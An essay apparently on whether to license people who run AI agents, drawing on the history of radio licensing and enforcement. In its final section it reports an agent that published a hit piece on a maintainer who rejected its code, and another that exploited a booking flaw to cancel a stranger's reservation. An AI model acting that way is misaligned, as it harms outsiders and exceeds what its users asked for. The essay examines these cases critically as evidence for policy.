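A case from the General Mobile Radio Service (GMRS), a personal two-way radio service, shows how unattended machines can keep local users off a channel. A repeater receives a signal and retransmits it, often from a hilltop, so that it reaches farther. GMRS has eight pairs of repeater frequencies for more than 300,000 licensees nationwide. In August 2026, the FCC cited a man in Georgia for linking nearly two dozen GMRS repeaters over the internet, according to *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026) from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of radio amateurs. With the repeaters linked, a single conversation could occupy a channel in many places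 at once. Amateurs, who have many more frequencies, are allowed to link their repeaters.

Lawsuits work badly against radio interference because each listener loses only a few minutes of conversation, too little to sue over, and often can't tell who was transmitting. A license can help by making people learn how to share a band before they use it, and by linking each station to a named license holder. This reason for licensing applies even when no one is in physical danger.

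### Why Congress licensed amateurs in 1912

According to *United States Early Radio History* (2007), Americans could set up a transmitter wherever they liked until late 1912. Early transmitters spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies, and amateurs often drowned out naval and commercial stations. The sinking of the *Titanic* that April made reliable radio at sea urgent. In August, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which made it illegal to operate a station without a license.

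The Act also kept amateurs off the longer wavelengths that other stations could use. Without special authority, private stations with no commercial business could not use wavelengths above 200 meters or more than one kilowatt of power. Other stations could choose a normal wavelength of up to 600 meters or above 1,600 meters, according to the Act's text on earlyradiohistory.us. The government could waive any of the Act's regulations where no interference would result, so interference was clearly the main concern.

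Congress restricted amateurs to poor wavelengths regardless of their skill, because it gave priority to ships, the Navy and commercial traffic. In the early 1920s, amateurs used wavelengths around and below 200 meters to send signals across the Atlantic, though experts had thought 200 meters was nearly useless over long distances.

### Coase's reply to the scarcity argument

In 1926, a court ruled that the 1912 Act did not let the government hold a broadcast station to its assigned frequency. Stations then changed frequencies and raised their power as they pleased, and Congress passed a stricter law in 1927. Many people concluded that frequencies are so scarce that the government has to decide who uses them.

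In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase replied that land is scarce too, but its owners, rather than the government, usually decide who may farm it, and they can sell it to someone who values it more. On his account, radio became chaotic because nobody had a well-defined right to a frequency. The government could define such rights, sell them and let the owners trade them.

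Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) explains that Coase also wanted to get the most value from the spectrum, counting interference as one of the costs, rather than to minimize interference. A silent band has no interference but is no use to anyone. Suppose a station could double its audience by raising its power, but this would spoil reception for a few of a neighbor's listeners. If the neighbor owned the right to clear reception, the station could offer to pay for the loss, and they would agree if the larger audience was worth more than the lost reception.

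Governments have adopted part of this idea and now usually award wireless licenses by auction. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) estimates that auctions have spared the US about $17 billion in losses, but notes that policy has stopped well short of the property rights Coase wanted.

Coase's argument refutes the claim that scarcity alone requires government licensing. It applies less to the amateur license, which doesn't ration anything because everyone who passes the exam can have one. Amateurs also use a frequency for minutes at a time, and on some bands their signals may reach listeners on another continent, so they could hardly negotiate a price with everyone affected. Coase himself accepted that general regulations may work better than trading when many people would have to agree.

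If a private club owned a radio band and let its members share it, the club would still need rules and might well test new members. The case for some kind of entry condition therefore comes from sharing the band, and would remain if the government sold it.

### License classes, examiners and call signs

Part 97 of the FCC's rules gives amateurs more frequencies as they pass more exams. The classes still open to newcomers, as set out in the eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* (2026), are:

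- Technician: one exam, with 26 of 35 questions to answer correctly. It opens all amateur bands above 50 MHz, plus parts of four shortwave bands at no more than 200 watts.
- General: a second exam of the same length. It opens at least part of every amateur shortwave band.
- Amateur Extra: a third exam, with 37 of 50 questions to answer correctly. It opens the rest.

Signals above 50 MHz usually stay fairly local, while shortwave signals can cross oceans. A beginner's mistakes above 50 MHz therefore tend to bother fewer people, much as a student pilot's solo flights put no passengers at risk. Some amateurs think the first license stage now allows too little. In 2018, ARRL petitioned the FCC to give Technicians more shortwave privileges, and it was still asking when Radio World published *ARRL Seeks Entry-Level HF Privileges in FCC Proposal*.

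At least three volunteer examiners must run each exam. They may not test their relatives or take payment beyond their expenses. They may delegate to other qualified examiners but remain accountable for the result. The FCC can make a licensee retake an exam and can cancel the license of anyone who doesn't turn up.

The exam questions come from a published pool at least ten times as large as the exam, so candidates can memorize the answers. That would be a serious weakness in a test of skill, but it matters less when the main purpose is to make sure people know the rules for sharing a band.

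The license is also cheap. In December 2026, the FCC ordered an increase in the application fee from $35 to $45, according to ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026). The license normally lasts ten years, so the new fee comes to $4.50 a year.

Each station must transmit its call sign at the end of a conversation and at least every ten minutes during one. This applies to nearly all unattended stations too. Listeners can then look up the call sign and complain to the licensee without involving the FCC.

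Identifying a station by its call sign depends on honesty, which was often lacking on Citizens Band when its users had call signs. One Ohio amateur radio operator allegedly jammed a frequency with recorded messages under somebody else's call sign. The FCC proposed a base fine of $7,000 for the interference and $1,000 for the failure to identify, according to ARRL's *FCC Proposes to Fine Ohio Radio Amateur for Malicious Interference*. FCC agents can also trace a signal without a call sign. In March 2026, they used direction finding to track an unlicensed operator to a house in Bell, California, according to an FCC notice (2026).

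### Local, remote and automatic control

The station licensee and the control operator share responsibility for a station, and they are often the same person. The licensee designates the control operator, and the FCC presumes that the licensee fills both roles unless the station's records name someone else. The control operator's license class determines what the station may do, so a Technician can't get General privileges by borrowing a General licensee's equipment.

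As of July 2026, the eCFR's *§ 97.105 Control operator duties* (2026) required the control operator to ensure the station's "immediate proper operation" under every type of control. Section 97.109 sets out where the operator must be.

Paragraph (a) requires every station to have at least one control point, the place where the control operator works. Paragraph (b) allows any station to be locally controlled, with the operator at the control point adjusting the equipment directly.

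Paragraph (c) allows remote control of any station. The operator must still be on duty at the control point but works the station through a link such as a radio channel or the internet. A separate section requires the station to have protection against unauthorized use and a device that stops it transmitting within three minutes if the link malfunctions. The licensee must also post a copy of the license at the station, with the name, address and telephone number of the licensee and a control operator.

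Paragraph (d) covers automatic control, in which devices and procedures keep the station within the rules and the control operator need not be at the control point. Only kinds of station that the rules specifically designate may run this way:

| Station | What it does | Main limits on automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeater | Retransmits other stations' signals so that they reach farther | Only on parts of the bands at wavelengths of 10 meters and below |
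| Beacon | Sends a signal so that others can study how radio waves travel | Listed frequencies; at most 100 watts |
| Auxiliary station | Links cooperating stations point to point | Only on parts of the bands at wavelengths of 2 meters and below |
| Digital station | Exchanges data, such as email | Listed frequencies; on most others, only narrow signals in reply to a station with a person in control |

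Under paragraph (d), automatic control must also stop if an FCC regional director notifies the station that it is transmitting improperly or causing harmful interference, and may not resume until the director approves. The station could still transmit with an operator at the control point if it no longer broke the rules. A beacon that gets such a notice must stop transmitting altogether. An amateur satellite must be built so that a command from the ground can switch it off whenever the FCC orders this.

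The FCC last amended section 97.109 in 2015. In February 2026 it deleted four obsolete provisions of Part 97, but ARRL's *Obsolete Part 97 Rules to be Deleted February 10, 2026* (2025) shows that none of them concerned station control. The FCC's *Implementation of the Final Acts of the World Radiocommunication Conference* (2026) took effect three days later and changed some amateur frequencies, but not the conditions for automatic control.

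### A repeater that begins to interfere

Suppose a woman with a General license owns a repeater and has designated a friend as its control operator. While both are asleep, a fault makes the repeater transmit continuously and block another repeater on the same frequency.

The friend has to correct the fault or switch the repeater off. The rules set no deadline for noticing a fault, but the friend must keep the station operating properly even if nobody has complained, and so can't wait for the FCC to call. The owner is equally responsible, even though she put the friend in charge.

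Local amateurs recognize a volunteer frequency coordinator, who recommends channels for repeaters. Owners don't have to use the coordinator, but the recommendations affect who must resolve the conflict between the two repeaters. If the coordinator has recommended only the other repeater, the woman has the primary responsibility for ending the interference. If the coordinator has recommended both or neither, the two owners are equally and fully responsible.

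If the interference continues, the regional director can notify the owner, who must then end automatic control. Even after repairing the fault, she can't leave the repeater unattended again without approval. If she ignores the notice, she risks a fine or the loss of her license.

If the equipment works properly and somebody uses it to send illegal messages, the repeater's control operator isn't accountable for retransmitting them inadvertently. But the control operator can tell the offender to stay off the repeater, and the FCC has backed such requests. In one warning letter, Laura Smith, a lawyer in its enforcement bureau, told an amateur that using a repeater again could lead to a fine, normally $7,500 to $10,000, or license revocation.

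Systems that pass messages from station to station have a more detailed rule. The control operator of the station where a message originated is primarily accountable for its content. Operators farther along the chain must stop forwarding an illegal message once they know about it. The operator of the first forwarding station must either verify which station the message came from or accept responsibility for any violation in it, so that someone is answerable even if the sender is anonymous.

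A fairly new Technician licensee near Pittsburgh had programmed a handheld radio to listen to the county's emergency channel, and he seems not to have known that it was also transmitting. According to Myers, in *FCC Warns Licensee on Out-of-Band Transmissions*, someone had activated the radio's "Audio Relay" feature, which turned it into a repeater that retransmitted the emergency traffic and interfered with it. FCC agents traced the signal to his home, and the interference stopped when he handed over the radio. The FCC gave him ten days to explain how he would keep it from happening again.

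He had passed an exam but made the mistake anyway. A rule requiring a person to keep a machine under control works only if that person understands which settings let it act alone.

### The dispute over automatic digital stations

Amateurs have argued for decades about unattended stations that exchange data on shortwave. The FCC did not allow them until July 1995, except under temporary permission for a trial. Many amateurs wanted them, but others feared that machines would transmit over existing conversations. The FCC's *HF Digital Communications in the Amateur Service* (1995) set two conditions in response. Two automatic stations may communicate with each other only in designated segments of each band. Elsewhere, an automatic station may only answer a station that has a person in control, and that person must prevent the automatic station from causing interference.

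The second condition has a technical weakness, because it makes the person calling answerable for interference that they may have no way of detecting. They can hear whether the frequency is clear at their own end, but the automatic station may be hundreds of miles away, and its reply may disrupt a conversation near the station that they cannot hear.

The argument came up again in 2019 over Winlink, a system that sends email by radio and is popular with sailors far from shore. Petition RM-11831 to the FCC proposed confining all automatic digital stations on shortwave to the designated segments. It would also have required transmissions that anyone could decode, according to Noonsite's *FCC Petition RM-11831 Threatens Amateur Radio Services* (2019). Other amateurs can't tell whether a message breaks the rules if they can't read it. Supporters pointed to repeated complaints of interference.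 Theodore Rappaport, a professor at New York University, backed the petition and said that some shortwave data was effectively encrypted, according to NYU WIRELESS, the research center he founded.

Winlink's defenders replied that the system keeps every message for its operators to review, which is more than most voice repeaters do. This reasonably answers the charge that nobody supervises the traffic, but other amateurs must still trust the people who run the system. If the signal were open, they could check the traffic themselves.

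The defenders had a stronger argument about space. In July 2019, ARRL's board decided to seek a similar restriction, which would also have covered data signals wider than 500 Hz from stations with a person in control. Winlink's *What Was the ARRL Thinking?* objected that on three bands the designated segment is only 5 kHz wide. A fast data signal can take up 2.8 kHz, so each of those segments has room for just one at a time. Moving all the traffic there would have protected other amateurs, but the automatic stations would have interfered with each other. ARRL said that it wasn't trying to shut Winlink down, and reactivated its committee on shortwave band planning to consider, among other things, wider segments.

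In November 2023, the FCC relaxed one limit on data signals by replacing a cap on their transmission rate with a maximum width of 2.8 kHz, the trade magazine In Compliance reported. It has not adopted the petition's proposed restriction on automatic stations. As of June 2026, an unattended station could still answer a call outside the designated segments if its signal was no wider than 500 Hz.

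## Checking that the rule can be enforced: the CB radio license

CB radio users in the United States needed a license until 1983. By the mid-1970s, the FCC was licensing almost anyone who filled in a form, and it could seldom identify the people who broke the rules. Until 1978, it could fine only license holders.

### Two minutes per application

The FCC opened the modern CB service in 1958 so that people could talk cheaply over short distances. Farmers and small businesses were typical early users. Applicants had to be adults, but an early-1960s article in Time noted that they took no test and only had to be able to sign their names. The CB license was therefore closer to registration than to the amateur radio license.

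The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the CB radio service in *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975). The number of licenses had grown from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the six months to June 1975. One license could cover several transmitters, and the FCC estimated that the licenses covered almost 6 million in total. Examiners spent an average of about two minutes on each application. A five-year license cost $4, less than a copy of the rules, which cost $5.35.

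Demand then grew much faster. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, reported in *C B Radio* (1976) that about 600,000 applications were arriving each month. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 20,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 125 examiners. Some buyers got tired of waiting and transmitted illegally, so the FCC let people start as soon as they had mailed the form, before anyone had looked at it.

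The FCC's list of users wasn't reliable either. The post office had sent back between 5,000 and 6,000 licenses, often because the address was wrong or the applicant had moved.

### Finding people who hid their names

The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB violations in fiscal year 1975, 55 percent of all its complaints about radio interference. Some came from neighbors whose televisions picked up the transmissions. GAO asked businesses whose CB licenses were about to expire how often their calls got through on the first attempt, and 62 percent of those that answered said half the time or less. Of the businesses that gave reasons for not renewing, 80 percent mentioned hobby users' chatter, which the rules had prohibited since 1965.

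Like amateur radio operators, CB users had to transmit call signs, but many used nicknames such as "Silver Fox" and "Bootlegger" instead. A quarter of the 9,600 violations that the FCC cited in fiscal year 1974 were failures to identify the station. That count is too low, because the FCC often heard violations but couldn't tell who had committed them.

To find an anonymous user, FCC engineers drove around with direction-finding equipment. GAO staff who went with them saw searches take up to 60 minutes. The FCC had wanted 13 traveling teams but could afford only four, or one for every 1.5 million authorized transmitters. Each team spent a few evenings in a city and moved on, with no lasting effect on violations. The FCC often measured a team's success by listening again on a Sunday evening, when people probably used their radios differently than at other times.

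The FCC considered requiring a device in every new CB radio that would automatically transmit an identifying code, but it never did so. The device would have stopped people from simply leaving out their call sign. But the FCC would have needed to know who owned each radio, and to update its records whenever someone sold one. It expected that it would take six to eight years for most radios in use to have the device, and that some owners would disable it.

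### Fines that reached only license holders

From 1962, the FCC could fine a licensed CB user $100 for each rule they willfully broke, up to $500 in total. It could not fine unlicensed users. It could send them a warning letter or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but it thought prosecution too severe for most cases. So a licensed user risked a fine for using an illegal amplifier, while an unlicensed user would usually get a letter for the same violation.

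Revoking a license could make this worse. The FCC revoked 282 licenses from 1972 to 1974, but people who kept transmitting after losing a license no longer faced these fines. They could be penalized only through a criminal case.

Many people used CB radios without a license. When the FCC inspected trucks that had them, it found that nearly 57 percent of the operators were unlicensed. This figure doesn't represent all CB users, because truckers routinely used CB to warn each other about police speed traps and so had a special reason to stay anonymous. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates put the unlicensed share of all violators at 50 to 80 percent.

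Most of these people had a simple reason not to apply for a license, which was that the radio worked just as well without one. Fear of fines probably doesn't explain why they went without. License holders paid $55,011 in fines in fiscal year 1974, or about 5 cents for each of roughly a million licenses. Avoiding fines was a stronger incentive for someone who planned to break the rules often.

Congress extended the FCC's fining power to "any person" in the *Communications Act Amendments of 1978*. This removed the unfair difference between the two neighbors, but the FCC still had to find them.

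### Why the license ended

In the *Communications Amendments Act of 1982*, Congress let the FCC authorize CB radio by rule, without individual licenses, if this would serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Act doesn't explain why Congress thought individual licenses might be unnecessary. CB users still had to follow the other rules, and the FCC could recruit volunteers from among them to listen for violations. The volunteers could send advisory notices but could not punish anyone.

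The FCC ended the license the following year. The agency admitted that the license had little value compared with the cost of administering it, according to *CB radio*, a May 1983 report in The Christian Science Monitor. The change covered about 6 million licensees, including people who flew model aircraft by radio, and was to save the agency more than $360,000 a year, or roughly 6 cents per licensee.

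Users also saved the trouble of applying, but the license had still been a very light burden. It failed because, with no exam and little use of call signs, the share of harm it prevented (r in the break-even test) must have been close to zero, so even a tiny burden would outweigh the benefit.

The FCC gave a fuller explanation in *Amendment of Parts 80 and 87 of the Commission's Rules* (1996), when it dropped individual radio licenses for many boats and aircraft. The change affected about 581,000 boat licenses and 131,000 aircraft licenses. Boats already identified themselves by name and aircraft by their FAA number, so the FCC didn't need radio licenses to identify them. Applicants had never had to show that they knew how to use a radio. Everyone shared the same channels, so the FCC didn't need licenses to assign them.

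The National Boating Federation objected that safety would suffer. But the Coast Guard said the license and its fees had discouraged people from carrying radios, and many boat owners had told their association they would rather go without a radio than pay. A license can therefore make an activity more dangerous if people give up safety equipment to avoid needing one.

Unlike boats and aircraft, CB users had no official name or number apart from the license, so ending it also ended any prospect of a list of them.

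### The rules that remained

Without licenses, the FCC relied more on rules about equipment. It certifies each type of CB transmitter and limits transmitters to 4 watts in ordinary voice use. A 1975 ban on amplifiers for CB frequencies covers their sale and import as well as use. In 1983, manufacturers also had to pack a copy of the CB rules with every radio.

Controlling the equipment makes sense when there are far fewer manufacturers than users. The FCC's *Review of Personal Radio Services Rules* (2010) gave the number of devices as the reason for authorizing most personal radio by rule, without individual licenses. It also proposed ending individual licenses for GMRS, the service with the hilltop repeaters, but GMRS users still need a license.

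Equipment rules are weaker once people have the equipment. Amplifiers sold before the ban still worked, and owners could modify a legal radio. An AI model that anyone can download raises a similar problem.

The FCC could still punish individuals. It normally has to send a person without a license a formal citation before it can fine them for a repeat violation, as it explained in its rules in 1997. The *Federal Communications Commission Authorization Act of 1983*, which became law that December, made an exception for CB so that the FCC could fine users for a first violation. This made fining a CB user easier when nobody had a license than fining an unlicensed user had been in 1975. In *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007), for example, the FCC proposed a $10,000 fine for two people in San Jose, California, who had used a modified CB radio on an unauthorized frequency.

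### Interference after 1983

Violations were already falling when the license ended. CB had about 14 million licensees in 1979, generally considered its peak, but only 5 to 8 million by May 1983. The Christian Science Monitor reported that violations had declined along with the number of users, and that the FCC had disbanded its special enforcement teams, partly because of budget cuts. Any improvement after 1983 could therefore have come from the end of the fad.

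Interference continued. In a House debate in November 2000, Representative Vernon Ehlers of Michigan described a constituent who couldn't use a television or cordless phone because a neighbor was transmitting at 100 watts (Congressional Record, *Regulations on Use of Citizens Band Radio Equipment*, 2000). The police said they had no jurisdiction. The FCC agreed that the neighbor was breaking the law but said it didn't have the staff to handle such cases nationwide. Ehlers then heard from people elsewhere with the same problem.

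Congress responded by letting state and local governments pass laws against illegal CB equipment and frequencies and have their police enforce those laws, but it did not bring back the license.

Another representative, Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, blamed the interference on a few users who were taking advantage of CB being unlicensed. But GAO had described the same illegal amplifiers and spoiled television reception when every user was supposed to have a license. The debate contained complaints but no figures, so it can't show whether interference was better or worse than in the 1970s.

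### Quello's case for a real test

In February 1984, the FCC abolished another group of licenses, for technicians in several radio services. Commissioner James H. Quello voted for the change but defended the idea of licensing. He argued in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1984) that a license that ensures basic competence can save the FCC from tracking down problems later.

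The technicians' license no longer did this. The FCC had not kept its tests up to date with technology, had let the questions circulate widely, and did not retest people when they renewed. Many license holders were highly skilled, but their licenses had "very little to do with" that skill. Quello therefore thought that abolishing the program merely acknowledged that it no longer served its purpose.

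His argument also applies to some CB users. Joseph Casey, who ran investigations for the FCC's field staff, told The Christian Science Monitor that many violators "just didn't know any better". They had plugged in a radio and copied what they heard. A short exam might have taught these people the rules before they annoyed anyone.

An exam would have done much less to stop truckers who knowingly broke the rules. It might also have led more people to skip the license, since many had not even sent in a form. A test saves enforcement effort only if it's hard to do the activity without taking the test. GAO also worried that strict licensing would hinder CB's many legitimate uses.

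### Why the driving license survives

Many people drive without a valid license too. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, found that these drivers were involved in about 18 percent of US fatal crashes from 2007 to 2009, though the crashes were not necessarily their fault.

Nobody has an exact count of drivers without a valid license, but DeYoung, Peck and Helander (1997) estimated their share in California from fatal two-vehicle crashes in which only one driver was at fault. The innocent drivers are roughly a random sample of drivers on the road, because they didn't cause the crash, and about 12 percent of them had no valid license. Compared with licensed drivers, people with a suspended or revoked license were 3.7 times as likely to cause a fatal crash, and people who had never had a license were 4.9 times as likely. This doesn't show that getting a license would have made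 them safer, since many had lost theirs by driving badly.

On this estimate, nearly nine in ten drivers had a valid license, compared with fewer than half of the truckers in the FCC's inspections. One reason for the difference is that cars carry license plates. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a pickup truck's plate and found that the registered owner's license had been revoked. The US Supreme Court ruled that the deputy could stop the truck, since nothing suggested that someone else was driving. A plate identifies the owner rather than the driver, but checking one is far quicker than an hour of direction finding.

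The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that police may not stop cars at random just to check licenses. But if a driver speeds or has a broken tail light, police have a reason to stop the car and can then ask for the license. The FCC's teams seldom had a similar chance to check CB users' licenses, except at truck inspections.

Insurance gives drivers another reason to get a license. Nearly every state requires drivers to have liability insurance, and insurers usually ask for a license number. A driver's license is also useful for renting a car or proving one's identity, while a CB license gave its holder almost nothing.

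People who never applied for a license can also be penalized. Driving without one is an offense in itself, and California police can impound the car for 30 days. Police can use this penalty on unlicensed drivers because they usually have a car, even though they have no license to revoke.

### Conditions for an enforceable license

Enforcement depends less on how many people a license covers than on how many there are for each person checking. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, far more than the number of people who ever used CB radio. But hundreds of thousands of police officers work near roads and deal with traffic as part of their job, while the FCC had four teams for millions of radios. Licensing a very common activity is therefore realistic only if someone is already in a position to notice violations or the government will pay people to look for them.

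To enforce a license, someone also has to be able to see or hear the activity and connect it to a person. CB users were easy to hear but hard to identify, so adding listeners alone would not have helped much. Complaints between amateur radio operators work because most of them transmit their call signs, and would fail if most used nicknames.

Punishing unlicensed users is essential, but officials have to find them first. The 1978 law gave the FCC the power to fine them when it still had no quick way to learn their names. A legislature creating a new license should work out how officials would find a person who never applied before it decides how large the fine should be.

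## Which reasons apply to people who run autonomous agents

Governments license drivers, pilots, gun buyers and radio amateurs for different reasons, and at least one reason would have to apply to people who run AI agents to justify licensing them. Five might apply: harm to people who did not agree to the risk, strain on shared resources, lack of competence, bad intent, and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what a machine did. A case from February 2026 is relevant to all five.

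### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free and widely used collection of code for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code. The change answered a request labeled "Good first issue" and was clearly AI-generated, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a blog entry about Shambaugh's post of the same title. Shambaugh rejected the change under a policy that requires human contributors. The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, which replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name.

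The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own machine. Shambaugh later worked out the timing from the account's public activity, in a post that the AI Incident Database (2026) reprinted. The agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack 8 hours in. It also posted an apology in that time but did not take the attack down.

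At first nobody knew whose agent it was. Its user came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In an explanation that Shambaugh (2026) published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the user said they had wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They said they gave the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from their own files, to protect their personal data. They also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

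The user supervised the agent very lightly. They had told it to look for projects, propose changes, respond to comments, blog about its work, and set its own reminders to do these things. Their replies were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user says they neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the user told it to act more professionally. They kept it running for six days after the attack and never explained why. The account went inactive after Shambaugh asked the user to shut the agent down.

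A short text file, which OpenClaw calls the agent's "soul", described how the agent should behave. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to champion free speech and not to back down when it was right. It prohibited leaking private information and being an "asshole", and allowed everything else. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the user doesn't know when two of the most combative lines appeared.

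### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the user's instruction or approval. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the user ordered the attack, or expected it and approved, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

The 5 percent figure seems reasonable. The agent's posts of around 1,000 words came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and they contained obvious factual errors of the kind that AI models make. The user's own post had spelling mistakes, a different style and a different kind of apostrophe.

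It is harder to tell whether the user ordered the attack. Fifty-nine hours of continuous activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the user could have typed an instruction in a few seconds. Shambaugh's main reasons for believing the user are that the agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, and that the "soul" file can explain its behavior. But the user is anonymous, could have invented the file, and has released no logs of the messages they sent. The 75 percent is a judgement by the person the agent attacked, though he is unlikely to be biased in the user's favor.

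If the user ordered the attack, the case is about malice, and the closest licensing comparison is a gun permit. If the user only ignored what the agent was doing, the case is closer to that of an unattended radio station.

### Harm to people who did not agree

This reason clearly applies to agents that can reach strangers. Shambaugh had not agreed to take part in anyone's experiment, and the agent attacked him by name. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. A news site then published an article about the case with quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and later retracted the article. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* adds that he lost much of his privacy by going public. Shambaugh believes his reply limited the damage, but he had unusual advantages. He recognized at once that the writer was an AI agent, and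 he had already removed his personal details from the databases of companies that sell them.

The user had taken precautions, but mostly for their own benefit. Running the agent on an isolated machine protected the user's files but not the people the agent wrote about.

A more recent case did less damage and began with a more ordinary request. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* described an Australian man, Andrew, who used an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent whether there was a way to move up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. Andrew asked it to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

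Andrew had asked a question, and the agent responded by taking away a stranger's place on a waiting list. That is a small harm, but Andrew could not have asked for the stranger's consent, because he didn't know what the agent was about to do.

Many agents never affect strangers. A programmer whose agent deletes the wrong file on the programmer's own computer is much like the lone ultralight flyer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that its customers' agents took through its models, and judged only 0.8 percent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure doesn't measure harm to others, because reversible actions can also do harm. People can delete a blog post, for example, but readers will already have seen it. The study also covers only one provider, so it would capture only part of the activity of a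 user who switches between several.

The two cases show that individuals' agents can harm outsiders, but nobody has counted how often this happens. Without a count, a legislature can't estimate the chance that a user seriously harms others in a year, which is the first number the break-even test requires.

### Strain on shared resources

Matplotlib's volunteers have limited time to check other people's code, and an agent can propose changes all night. MJ Rathbun also sent proposals to other projects, and kept sending them after the attack. The problem resembles interference on a radio band. Each of an agent's proposals takes a volunteer only a little time, but enough of them can crowd out everyone else's.

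The best figures come from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests. Volunteers screen the papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were taking up much of the volunteers' time by submitting many poor papers. As a result, other authors could wait days or weeks.

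arXiv tried several remedies in 2026. In January it began to require that new authors get an endorsement from an existing one, where previously an academic email address had been enough. This is the nearest thing in the story to an entry test, although it didn't affect people who were already authors. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contained clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

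On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. The cap rations the volunteers' time without testing anyone, the reverse of the amateur radio license. It is simple to run because nobody has to judge an author's ability, but it lets someone submit two worthless papers while a careful researcher with three good ones has to wait. Avasthi (2026) complains that even rejected papers count toward the limit, and that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

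Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only about 1 percent. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the total would have grown faster without the cap. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

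A cap on each person's submissions doesn't limit the total, even if everyone obeys it. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's figure. The cap might still help if it stops a few people from submitting dozens of papers, which is the problem Dietterich described. The total is a poor measure of whether it helps, and how long other authors now wait would be a better one.

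This reason for licensing applies only in part. The strain is real, but arXiv's figures cover everyone who uses AI to help write papers, including people who check every sentence, so they don't show how much of the strain comes from unsupervised agents. Whoever runs the shared resource can also ration it, as arXiv did, without government licensing. But rationing requires knowing who is behind each agent, because one person could otherwise get around a limit of two per person by setting up twenty agents under twenty names.

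### Competence

The Claude Code part of Anthropic's study is the most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

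This account of how supervision changes is believable, but the study didn't measure harm to other people, so it doesn't show that experienced users cause less of it. An interruption might prevent a disaster, or the user might have lost patience. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons the study lists was to protect someone else.

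There are other explanations for the pattern too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. At the time, Claude Code also asked for approval of every command and file change unless the user changed the settings, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes, so part of the increase in automatic approval may be people finding a setting they had always wanted. The data also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day, and probably differed from casual users from the start.

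Programming is also easy to supervise, because a user can run the code and see whether it works, but there is no such test for an insulting blog post. To show that experience makes users safer for others, researchers would have to compare how often new and experienced users harm outsiders when their agents do similar work, and no one seems to have made that comparison.

The individual cases don't suggest that a lack of technical skill was the problem. MJ Rathbun's user could isolate a machine, combine models from several companies and set up an agent that managed its own schedule. Andrew worked for an AI company. Both would probably have passed a written exam on how agents work.

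A test could still have covered useful points, such as whether an agent should publish claims about a named person before its user has read them, or what an agent may do when its user asks, "is there a way to move up the list?" Andrew might have learned something from the second point. MJ Rathbun's user seems less likely to have needed the first, since they had told the agent to blog frequently and then to handle comments without asking. They seem to have known roughly what they were leaving unsupervised, and not to have cared much.

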